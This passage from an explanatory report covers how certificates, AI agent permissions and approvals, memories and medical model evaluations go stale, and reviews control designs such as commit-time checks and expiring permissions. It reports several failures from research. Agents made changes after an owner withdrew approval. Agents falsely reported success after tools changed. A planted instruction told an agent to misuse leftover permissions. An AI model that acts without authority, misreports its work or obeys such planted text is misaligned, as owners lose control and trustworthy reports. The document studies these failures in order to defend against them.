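Visitors may also keep receiving the old certificate after a successful renewal, as the theory about British Airways illustrates. 12happy, which sells monitoring, recommends checking from outside the network which certificate each server presents. Site owners need an alarm of this kind because Let's Encrypt stopped emailing expiry warnings in June 2025, according to its *Upcoming Features*.

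### Dependence on the issuer

Critics object that short lifetimes make every site depend on its issuer being reachable. Pingoru's *Service outage* (2026) lists three major outages at the issuer ZeroSSL in the first half of November 2026. Existing certificates keep working during such an outage, so their remaining lifetime gives sites time to renew after it ends. Cloudflare's *SSL Certificate Provisioning Issue* (2026) noted that trouble deploying some new certificates on 11 November did not affect those already in use.

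Suppose an issuer is unreachable for three days and its customers renew at two thirds of the certificate lifetime, spread evenly over time. No 47-day certificate would expire before the issuer returned. With 160-hour certificates, about 17% of sites would have their certificates expire during the outage, because they were due to renew in its first 19 hours.

A renewal program can start early, keep trying and turn to a second issuer if the first does not respond. Sites that automate renewal can also replace a certificate quickly in an emergency, which would have helped GoDaddy's customers. But two issuers may share a weakness, such as their reliance on the public logs in which major browsers require certificates to appear. In 2025 Feisty Duck reported that three logs had malfunctioned in a single month and had to shut down.

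An issuer may also be unwilling to help. Kommersant's *У российских сайтов вновь начали отзывать сертификаты безопасности* (2026) reported in November that dozens of Russian organisations under EU and US sanctions might have their certificates revoked, and named GlobalSign as the issuer. Many programs would ignore a revocation but reject an expired certificate. Shorter lifetimes therefore give issuers more power over their customers. Expiring licences for AI chips would give similar power to whoever holds the signing key.

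### Renewing the approval of an AI model

Short-lived certificates are practical because their validity depends mainly on whether the applicant controls the domain, which a machine can check in seconds. AI agents' credentials are similar, since a server can check that a key still belongs to an agent and that the agent's owner still wants it to work. The lessons from certificates should therefore apply fairly directly to these credentials, including the need for an alarm when renewal fails and enough time to repair the failure.

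An AI model's approval doesn't rest on any such fact. The delivery robot's obstacle model may work well in most districts and badly in one, and a proper renewal takes a new round of labelled tests. Cutting the approval period from a year to 47 days would therefore add much more work than the same cut does for certificates. The 75% reduction in stale time also doesn't apply to AI models, because it depends on when domains change hands and keys leak.

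If a company automates the renewal but not the test, the approval gets a new expiry date while still relying on old test results. Ma and colleagues noticed a mild form of this problem on the web, where unattended software can renew a certificate for a domain that its owner is about to sell. The Forum separately limits the reuse of domain checks, and a similar rule could help with AI models. Each approval could state both how long it lasts and how old the test results behind it may be when it is issued. A 30-day approval based on tests no more than 60 days old would then never rely on results older than 90 days.

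Expiry dates would be harder to enforce for a robot's obstacle model than for a web certificate. Four companies make the browsers most people use, and an expired certificate fails because those browsers check its date. An obstacle model runs just as well after its approval expires, unless the robot's own software prevents it from starting.

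## Experiments on whether language models notice outdated information

A language model might be able to act as its own runtime monitor. The statistical monitors discussed earlier track a number an engineer chose in advance, but a language model can use general knowledge to recognise changes nobody planned for. If a user mentions a broken leg, an assistant needs no special rule to infer that the user won't be cycling to work. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested whether models do this.

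### A remark that changes an earlier fact

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, used 400 scenarios that language models drafted and human experts reviewed. In their main example, a user mentions cycling to work every day. Months later the user reports breaking a leg at basketball and asks how to recover. The new remark makes the old one stale without mentioning cycling. The researchers placed both conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all:

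- A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work.
- A question with a false premise asks for a bicycle maintenance plan, since the user rides every day. A good answer corrects the premise.
- A request for advice asks for a commuting plan for the week and mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg.

The broken leg example is a propagated conflict, in which a change in one fact undermines another. In a co-referential conflict, both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user says they live in Seattle and later mentions setting up the utilities in a new Portland apartment.

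The table gives the percentage of good answers, with co-referential conflicts before the slash and propagated conflicts after it. The row for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the project's code page, icedreamc's *STALE and CUP-Mem*.

| Model | Direct question | False premise | Request for advice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
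| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 / 21 | 10 / 9 | 42.5 / 36.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score of any model without added memory software. It usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but usually accepted questions that assumed the old fact was still true, as real users' requests often do. None of the tested models is newer than March 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

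With LightMem, a program that stores an assistant's memories and searches them for each question, the answer was usually wrong even when the search had found the new remark, so losing track of the remark was not the main problem. When a question had a false premise, the search found the remark in 77.5% of cases, but the answer was wrong in 99% of those. For requests for advice, the answer was wrong in 78.6% of the cases where the search had found the remark.

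An outdated memory can make a model's answers less accurate even when the search ranks the current one first. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 892 real facts that changed over time, such as the team a cyclist rides for, to compare two memory designs that always ranked the same statement first. One design removed outdated versions, and the other left them among the results. When the results showed no dates, leaving the outdated versions in lowered accuracy by 29.5 percentage points with one model and 65.6 with another.

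CUPMem, the memory design by Chao and colleagues, updates old memories as each new conversation arrives. A language model compares the new information with stored memories, including those on related subjects, so if the user mentions an injury, it also checks memories about their commute. For each old memory, the model either keeps it, marks it as stale, replaces it or marks the current state as unknown. The assistant may then use only memories that are still active. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68%, but the assistant's advice remained weak. For example, it could recognise that the user no longer cycled and still fail to produce a suitable commuting plan.

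*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested CUPMem with a Qwen model on a small set of propagated conflicts, using a different test procedure. CUPMem scored 80.6%, compared with 33.3% for plain memory, but used about nine times as many tokens.

Every STALE scenario contains a real change, so the scores do not account for false alarms. Suppose an assistant has stored 200 facts and ten are stale. A checker that finds nine of the ten but wrongly rejects 5% of the rest would discard about as many good facts as stale ones. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one example, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot. The expected answer is that the user no longer lives there, but the user could be on holiday.

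### Results on newer models

In *When Memory Spans Months*, the company Genies tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and gave them scores out of 100 that reward current facts and penalise outdated ones. The models scored between 13 and 25 on remembering facts from three months of simulated conversations, and between 48 and 73 on recommendations. The test covered only one simulated user, and a low score can mean either that a model used outdated facts or that it failed to recall current ones.

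*AdaExploreBench* (2026) tested agents in environments that changed during the task. In 36.3% of the relevant episodes, the agents gave the same assessment before and after the change. For GPT-6-Luna, the figure was 65.6%. *LiveGeo* (2026) tested agents on geographic tasks. In about a third of the runs where the agent had already looked up a fact, it never rechecked that fact after it changed.

*Words to World* (2026) tests larger models, but on whether they act at the right time, which is a different skill from noticing outdated facts. Claude Opus 5 met all the timing requirements on 10 of 15 tasks, and OpenAI's Astra and Sol each did so on 8. These tests differ too much to establish a trend, but none is evidence that newer models have solved the problem.

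### Judging how much time has passed

Once a broken leg heals, the old fact about cycling may become true again, so an assistant has to consider how long ago the user mentioned the injury.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, studied when agents repeat an earlier tool call. An agent that looked up a share price three hours ago should check it again before quoting it, but has no reason to look up the radius of the Earth twice. The researchers prepared 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, each in versions with a short, a medium and a long gap before the user's last question. At least five people judged each version on whether the agent should repeat the call. The researchers kept only the 3,016 versions where these judges showed a clear preference, which excludes borderline cases.

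The score averages how often a model made the call when people wanted it and how often it refrained when they did not. A model that always repeats the call gets 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing.

The researchers tested 18 models from the same generation as OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, both from 2025. Without timestamps, the models had no way to know how long the gap was, and the best one scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, most models made more calls, whether or not people wanted one, and no model scored above 65%.

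When the researchers stated the length of the gap, most models did no better and the rest improved by at most 4%, so calculating it was not the main difficulty. A general reminder to consider the time also had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably, but few of the others.

Training five small open models on human preferences from 50 of the settings worked much better, sharply raising their scores in the 26 settings they had not seen. Models may therefore fail to notice outdated information more because of how developers train them than because of a fixed limit. However, the test measures agreement with human judgement, and people can misjudge how often something changes, such as a bank's interest rate.

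### Preparing for an appointment that has passed

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, tested whether agents use the date once they know it. In one case, a user has booked a medical check-up for 6 May, and the agent's notes contain advice on how to prepare. On 5 June the user returns to the conversation and asks how to plan the evening. The agent can call a clock tool, but it has no record of whether the user went to the appointment.

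The study, from November 2026, collected 940 responses from five models, four of which provided their written reasoning. These four compared dates almost perfectly in a separate test, and they called the clock in 157 of 168 cases when the user's message omitted the date. Yet in 116 of 346 responses after the event, the reasoning noted that the date had passed but the answer still treated the event as upcoming. On 5 June, for instance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash told the user to write down the details of the 6 May appointment and go to bed early.

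DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this mistake in 58 of 87 responses and Qwen3.5-397B in 53 of 88, but hy3 made it in only 5 of 87. The newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made it in none of its 84 responses.

The way the researchers supplied the time also mattered. The following counts include all five models.

| Information about the time | Answers that treated the past event as upcoming |
|---|---|
| A clock the model could call | 73 of 124 (59%) |
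| The current date in the user's message | 32 of 132 (24%) |
| A clock reading inserted before the answer | 48 of 188 (26%) |
| A statement that the event date had passed | 0 of 189 |

In the last condition, software outside the model compared the dates, and the mistake disappeared. However, 102 of the 189 answers used wording associated with a completed event, although the user might have missed the appointment. The word search used for this count also matched hedged wording, so fewer than 102 answers may have assumed that the user attended. A better note to the model would include both facts: the date has passed and the outcome is unknown.

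The experiment was designed to encourage the mistake. The notes included an earlier plan to rest tonight and continue tomorrow, and the user asked for advice based on what the assistant already knew. STALE's questions with false premises are also deliberately difficult. Such experiments can show that a model may have the updated information and still act on the old, but they cannot measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

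### Feeding the time directly into the model

A timestamp in the text can be missing or false. In August 2026, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, tried supplying the elapsed time to a model outside its text. They converted the number of elapsed seconds, τ, into 31 values, made up of sines and cosines on 15 time scales and log(1 + τ). At 35 points inside the model, small trained modules used these values to adjust its internal state *h*:

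*h*′ = *h* + α ⊙ (γ ⊙ *h* + β).

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers item by item. The time determines γ and β, and α controls how strongly they affect each part of the state.

The text supplied everything except the elapsed time, τ, which the model received separately. For example, the text might give the period for which a stored copy of a file remained valid. The model had to reuse the copy if τ was below that limit and refresh it otherwise. Qwen2.5-3B, a small and now old model, chose the right action 93% of the time with τ and 55% without it. The same base model reached 99% when trained on timestamps in the text, and a program that applied the rules directly scored 100%.

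When the researchers gave the model the wrong time, it chose the action that fitted that time in about 90% of the cases where the action was available. It also scored only 51% on a kind of task that had appeared in its training only in combination with others. Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks, and their results support this. Supplying the time outside the text protects it from users who write false dates, but the system still depends on an accurate clock, as a lease does.

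None of the experiments on elapsed time tested a system in which an outside clock blocks an action after its time limit. In such a system, a model could ignore the date and propose an outdated action, but the system would not carry it out. Experiments on approvals that go stale before use are closer to this case.

### Tools that change without notice

A clock is less useful when a change is neither scheduled nor announced. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2026, including GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, with tools that changed between tasks. In one test, an agent creates a calendar event and enters the participants in a field called "attendees", which the service then renames "guests". For the next event, the agent receives a tool description with the new name but uses the old one. The service accepts the request but ignores the unrecognised field,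 so the agent reports success to the user even though the calendar entry lists no participants.

In another test, the documentation did not explain what a value meant, such as whether priority 1 or 4 was the highest. Agents with up-to-date experience of the tool always succeeded, agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of runs, and agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 23%. Experienced agents rarely searched the documentation before acting (at most 6% of runs). When the documentation was complete, agents with outdated experience still reported success in 347 of their 348 failed runs.

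Xu and colleagues tried several remedies.

| Addition to the task | Success with complete documentation | Success with incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Instruction beside the request to read the documentation | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to check the stored result and correct mistakes | 91% | 69% |

Checking the result helped in both cases because the agent only had to compare the stored event with the user's request, without first suspecting a change. The check more than doubled the number of model calls, and it comes too late for irreversible actions, such as sending a message. When the documentation was complete, a notice that the service had been updated, with a version number, raised success only from 46% to 50%.

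The study also found a problem with tests that use invented histories. When the researchers wrote the history of the agent's earlier task themselves and included a check of the result, the agent often copied the check, and the measured harm from outdated experience fell to about a fifth of what it was when the agent had done the earlier task itself. STALE and both studies of elapsed time in conversations also used invented histories, so the models might score differently with histories of their own.

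A language model can still be useful as an additional monitor. Before an important action, the system could query the model directly about whether each assumption still holds, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better on direct questions than on prompts with false premises. If the model reports a change, the system can switch to safe mode. A report of no change should not extend a lease or override another monitor.

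## Experiments with approvals and permissions that expire

An approval can be correct when a checker gives it and wrong by the time the system acts on it. Suppose a program adjusts a wireless network every quarter of a second, but a language model needs two seconds to check each adjustment. The program then acts on every approval eight steps late, and the network keeps changing in the meantime. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

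### Approvals that are eight steps old

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how often approvals go stale during such a delay, and tested a way to make them expire. It used simulators of five systems that adjust themselves while running, and set a limit on one measurement for each system. In the sensor network DeltaIoT, for example, an action was acceptable if the network lost no more than 10% of its messages.

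The researchers recorded each simulation and replayed it. They took an action proposed at one step and used the same checking program to judge it again, unchanged, against the conditions recorded some steps later. After eight steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3% of cases in the least affected system and 48.4% in the most affected. These figures include refusals that would have become approvals, where relying on the old verdict misses an opportunity but causes no danger.

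A faster checker would help some systems much more than others. In a simulated online marketplace, the share of verdicts that had changed rose from 16.5% after a one-step delay to 32.7% after eight steps. In DeltaIoT, the share was already close to 48% after one step, so cutting the delay from eight steps to one would have barely reduced it.

Shraga and colleagues therefore gave each approval its own lifetime, based on how close the system was to its limit and how much it had been moving:

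lifetime in steps = distance to the limit / recent movement per step.

Suppose DeltaIoT is losing 6% of its messages. The limit is 10%, so the distance is 4 percentage points. If the loss rate has recently moved by 1 point per step, an approval lasts four steps. An approval that is eight steps old has therefore expired, and the system uses its fallback. If the loss rate had moved by only 0.4 points per step, the approval would have lasted ten steps and would still be valid at eight.

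"Recent movement" is a running average that gives the latest change a weight of one tenth and the previous average a weight of nine tenths. Approvals have a maximum lifetime so that a period of little movement can't produce one that lasts indefinitely.

The table shows how many approvals were correct when given but wrong eight steps later.

| System | What it controls | Without expiry | With the adaptive lifetime |
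|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | Sensor network | 24.0% | 0% |
| SimTune | Settings of a cloud-computing simulator | 24.7% | 0% |
| mRUBiS | Repairs to an online marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Switch | Choice of image-recognition model | 6.8% | 0% |
| Simdex | Assignment of computing jobs | 3.4% | 0.6% |

A rule could achieve such figures by rejecting nearly everything, so how much it reduces performance matters too. The researchers measured this effect only in DeltaIoT, where the mean reward was -960 both without expiry and with the adaptive lifetime. A rule based only on the distance to the limit lowered it to -1050, and a fixed deadline to -1200.

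The comparison puts the fixed deadline at a disadvantage because every approval in the test was exactly eight steps old. A shorter deadline rejects all of them and a longer one rejects none, so -1200 is probably the result of running on the fallback all the time. In a real system, some approvals arrive quickly, and a deadline would reject only the slow ones.

The adaptive lifetime is a rule of thumb without guarantees, because it uses a recent average rate of change rather than the fastest possible change, which the safety margins in the Simplex proofs use. If DeltaIoT's loss rate suddenly began to rise by 0.03 per step, it would pass the limit on the second step, but the approval in the example would still last four steps. Shraga and colleagues also assumed that nobody was manipulating the system and that the fallback was acceptable.

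The approvals in the main test came from the checking program, not from a language model. In a separate test on DeltaIoT, four language models approved actions, and between 11.5% and 36.8% of their approvals were wrong eight steps later, including some that had been wrong from the start. The researchers have not yet combined the adaptive lifetime with a language model's approvals.

### Checking authority as the action takes effect

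A system doesn't need to estimate how long an approval will last if it checks the approval again when the action becomes permanent. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls this commit-time authorization. The service that makes the change requires an approval that is still in force, covers exactly this action, and rests on facts that are still current. It checks the approval and makes the change in one indivisible step, so nobody can withdraw the approval in between.

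In the main experiment, agents carried out 18 tasks that involved reading a record, preparing a change and writing it. Their instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. Santos-Grueiro first ran the tasks without the final check and counted how many of 36 runs ended in an unauthorized change.

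| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter refused some runs. The agents' ordinary tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes, so carelessness does not explain all of the high counts without a signal. Even so, GPT went ahead in 8 of those 14 cases and Gemma in 13. A status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet did in only 12.

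With the final check there were no unauthorized changes, but this follows from the design, because the service and the scoring program applied the same rule. The amount of useful work lost is more informative. The service did not refuse any writes when the approval stayed valid. In 42 runs with a change, each model could still have finished properly, for instance by rereading the record and asking again. GPT finished properly in 30 of them, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9.

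Santos-Grueiro also had agents fix bugs in real software and publish the result. The owner withdrew permission to publish after the agent had read the approval. A baseline that checked only whether the code repository had changed let GPT, Fable and Sonnet publish in all 12 runs. Their code passed its tests each time, so a score based on the quality of the work would not have shown the problem. The final check blocked all 12 publications when permission had been withdrawn and allowed all 12 when it remained. In 11 of the blocked runs, the agent then published to a separately approved test site that the instructions had named as the fallback. In the other run, it stopped.

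In an experiment with separate services for approvals and records, an ordinary recheck shortly before the write was not enough. It caught every approval that the owner had withdrawn before the recheck but missed every one withdrawn between the recheck and the write.

Two separate services cannot check and write in one step, so the approval service issues a reservation, in effect a very short lease for a single action. When one program handled 16 requests at once, it typically needed 342 milliseconds to use a reservation, so almost none succeeded with an expiry of 100 milliseconds. With a separate program for each request, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds and about 96% succeeded. Extending the expiry to 300 milliseconds raised the success rate above 99%. Like any lease, a reservation can remain valid after a revocation until it expires.

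Stale approvals may be less common in practice than approvals that never applied to the agent's action. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In five, an approval survived a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting an approved script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the agent ran. Thirteen of the 17 flaws came from one product, so the proportions may not hold for others.

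### Permissions that end with a subtask

A final check needs something to withdraw the permission once the reason for it is gone. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested a program called Portico that does this for coding agents. In one task, an agent adds a timeout setting to a file and finds that a second file needs the setting too. It asks for access to the second file, and Portico grants it because a written contract for the task lists that file as one the agent may need. When the tests pass, Portico withdraws the access. The agent cannot extend its access by claiming that it still has work to do, because only events such as test results or a person's decision determine when access ends.

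Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Each version was run ten times, and the agent finished its task every time. The agent then tried to read the second file again, which Portico blocked in every run and the other version allowed in every run. In six further cases, a planted instruction told the agent to reuse an old permission to change files, alter the version history or contact an outside server. Portico blocked all six actions, while the other version carried them out.

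These tests confirm that the program works, but they cannot show how often agents misuse leftover permissions on their own. In 14 tasks based on real software projects, no agent took a forbidden action under any arrangement, even full access.

On one set of coding tasks, agents completed fewer runs with Portico (161 of 185) than with a fixed list of permitted tools (180 of 185). But the fixed list let agents stray outside the task in about 8% of runs, while Portico never let them do so. Part of the drop in completed runs came from Portico's narrow starting permissions. When Portico didn't allow agents to request further access, only 21% of runs succeeded.

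A different set of runs, on real projects, gives a better measure of how withdrawal itself affects task completion. Agents completed 31 of 42 runs with Portico and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. The failures occurred when a permission ended before the follow-up work, and either the contract offered no way to renew it or the agent did not ask. As with the delivery robot's table, the return to normal operation needed to be designed as carefully as the trigger.

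### News that arrives after a decision

Withdrawing a permission requires someone to know that the reason for it no longer holds. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, studied how a system finds this out after it has already made a decision. In their example, a user asks at 13:05 for a restaurant for 20:30, and an assistant picks the best one nearby. At 18:40 the electricity company announces emergency works at a substation. The notice doesn't mention the restaurant, but the substation supplies the district the restaurant is in.

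Better research at 13:05 could not have prevented this. If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, and Δ is the time between deciding and acting, the chance that the fact still holds at the time of the action is at most

*e*<sup>−λΔ</sup>.

If a fact has a 2% chance of changing each hour, a decision made seven hours and 25 minutes ahead has at most an 86% chance of being based on a fact that still holds. Only information that arrives after the decision can raise that chance.

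Merimi and colleagues proposed a ledger of open decisions. When an assistant chooses a restaurant, for example, it also records which events would spoil the plan, including a power cut at the local substation. A search program compares each new notice with these "watch conditions". Shortly before acting, the assistant reads any matches and either keeps its choice or switches to an alternative.

The researchers tested this on 128 fictional decisions, half of which needed to change. The table gives the percentage that ended up correct.

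| News delivered to the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Matches with the text of the decision | 78.9 | 60.2 | 55.5 |
| Matches with the text and watch conditions | 91.4 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Everything published | 91.4 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Only related news, chosen with the answer key | 99.2 | 70.3 | 59.4 |

The weaker models abandoned many correct decisions. Given only related news, Ministral 8B corrected all 64 decisions that needed correcting but abandoned 52 of the 64 that were right. Qwen3-235B also corrected all 64 but abandoned 38 of the right ones. Claude abandoned none. Ministral and Qwen reacted to almost any disruption and rarely checked when it applied. They dropped every plan affected by a disruption that would end before the activity began.

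Ordinary code can do part of that check. In another set of 75 decisions, the researchers used a filter to remove notices of disruptions that would start after the activity. Qwen made 69 correct decisions with the filter and 64 without it, but a difference that small could be due to chance. GPT-6.1 Sol got 74 right with or without the filter, so newer models may need less help.

All the news in the experiment was true, and the assistant had every relevant link when it made the decision. A real ledger would miss dependencies that nobody had recorded, so the decision would still need an expiry date to cover them.

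### Backup models for missing data

In these experiments the fallback was usually to refuse or to choose something else. Polleti, Sassi Del Sant and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*, instead describe a system that keeps working with less information. Their employer, the payment company Trustly, estimates fraud risk in bank payments with a model that relies on data from many banks, any of which may fail to respond.

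If a bank's data is missing, the system switches to a model trained without that data. If the main model is slow or briefly unavailable, the system may retry it or use one of the other models. If none responds, a small model built into the payment software makes the decision.

Retries use up time that the fallback needs. In the paper's example, the system must answer within 300 milliseconds and waits 100 for each attempt, so three failed attempts leave no time for a backup. The system can run the main and backup models at the same time, but that multiplies the computation needed, so Polleti and colleagues suggest doing it only for large payments.

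Preparing for every combination of missing data also takes many more backup models as the number of data groups grows. Three groups need six backups, one for each combination that leaves some but not all of the groups available. Five groups would need 30. (The paper gives the number as the factorial of the number of groups, which is also six for three groups but would be 120 for five.) The paper recommends keeping only the backups that perform noticeably better than a simpler one.

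Performance was scored by how well a model finds rare frauds without flagging honest payments. The largest gap between the main model and an ordinary backup was about 9%. The small built-in model was about 58% worse, but it handled less than one payment in ten million. At five million payments a month, that would be at most one every two months, so this last fallback has had little testing in real use.

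The design shows that a company can build graceful degradation in steps and measure in advance what it will give up at each step. It is weaker evidence that the steps prevent losses, because Polleti and colleagues did not compare fraud with and without the steps. The system also has to detect that data is missing or faulty, so it might not take any of the steps if a bank keeps sending plausible but outdated figures.

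### Approving without reading

Permissions that expire quickly could make people less careful. If a person had to renew an agent's 20-minute write permission by hand, they would get 24 requests in an eight-hour day. With three such permissions they would get 72, which might tempt them to grant the standing approvals that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warned about.

There is a good deal of evidence that people approve requests from AI agents without much thought. Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. This figure alone is weak evidence of careless approval, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

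Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the website Hyrax, the testers saw 1,053 of these commands and blocked 143 (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall over time. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with its automated reviewer, so it had an interest in the outcome.

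The decline from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but even the fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so reducing the number of requests would solve only part of the problem. Many requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain any code.

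Developers describe similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. The true figures are probably worse, because people tend to overstate their diligence.

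People can reasonably become less careful with an agent that has proved reliable. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who review code written by AI approve more of it over time and write 28% fewer comments. The paper attributes this mainly to habit, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But a reviewer with good reason to trust the code would also have less to comment on. A later paper, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found the same change in behaviour but no decline in the language of the reviews.

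One experiment counts against the idea that fewer approval requests lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group decided on every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

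The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group with rules blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the other group. Most of its rules (114 of 140) were set to "ask", and participants usually approved the resulting requests. Yan's experiment was probably too short for fatigue to develop, since participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions. Some participants in the group with rules also joined later and were not randomly assigned. Still, the result shows that people who choose to be asked about an action may approve it even when it is excessive.

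These findings are an objection to having people renew permissions, which most of the designs in this section do not require. Shraga's rule computes how long each approval lasts, software runs the final check in commit-time authorization, and Portico withdraws permissions without human input. A program can also renew a permission if it can verify the facts that justify the permission, as certificate issuers do. People would then make only the decisions that software cannot, such as whether a task is still worth doing.

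It may also help to ask people to approve larger steps. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, though they approve nearly all of its individual commands. Users may read plans more closely, or they may disagree with them more often. A renewal request that described the next hour's work would at least give users a plan to judge.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions a sandbox as another way to avoid constant approval requests. A sandbox is an isolated space where the agent's tools can do little damage, so most actions need no approval. Maintaining it takes effort because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

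Automated review needs a fallback of its own. If Claude Code's reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. Such repeated blocks are unusual, so the user has a reason to look closely. But Anthropic's test suggests that even people who are fresh miss most dangerous commands. Stopping the session would therefore be the safer fallback for an agent that can do serious damage.

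## Studies of how long deployed models and their test results stay valid

The approval of a single action can become outdated in seconds, but the approval of a whole AI model often rests on tests that are months old. Those results may no longer apply if the model's surroundings change, as when a robot trained in summer has to work in snow. The model itself can also change while keeping the same name, because many companies use models hosted by a provider, which can alter or withdraw them.

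### A hospital alert in the first weeks of the pandemic

In 2020 many American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts that April, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses said there were too many.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The model flagged 9% of patients a day three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and 21% three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

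Wong and colleagues counted alerts but did not measure accuracy, so the count does not prove that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have needed an alert. Even a correct alert could be unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis response around bacteria, and COVID-19 is a viral disease.

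Nurses' complaints prompted this switch to the fallback. A simple runtime monitor could have triggered it somewhat earlier, because the share of patients flagged never exceeded 10% in the eight weeks before the first case but reached 15% two weeks after that case. The fallback was easy to provide because doctors and nurses could still diagnose sepsis themselves.

The model also had a problem that predated the pandemic. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent skill came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A monitor that compares today's performance with last year's would miss this fault, because the assumption that the model could warn doctors early was wrong from the start.

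### Monitoring medical AI since then

Medical models often, but not always, get worse with age. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of software that analyses tissue samples, cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which performance declined in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. The combinations came from several fields, and the review warns against treating 91% as a forecast for pathology. It recommends that laboratories set warning and stop thresholds in advance, suspend a tool when safety is threatened, and assess the effect of any new scanner or tissue stain before switching the tool back on.

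Few hospitals have reported doing anything like this. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists many techniques for detecting drift, including the CUSUM test, but only a few recent reports of monitoring in practice. In the interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, people who work with medical AI commonly described models that failed on new data. One described a model that worked well for one group of patients but not for others. That model may have been unsuitable for the other groups from the start, so such reports are weak evidence of how fast models become outdated.

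Monitoring is harder when software reports X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals can then no longer compare the program's reports with radiologists' reports. It suggests that radiologists check a random sample of the X-rays the program calls normal.

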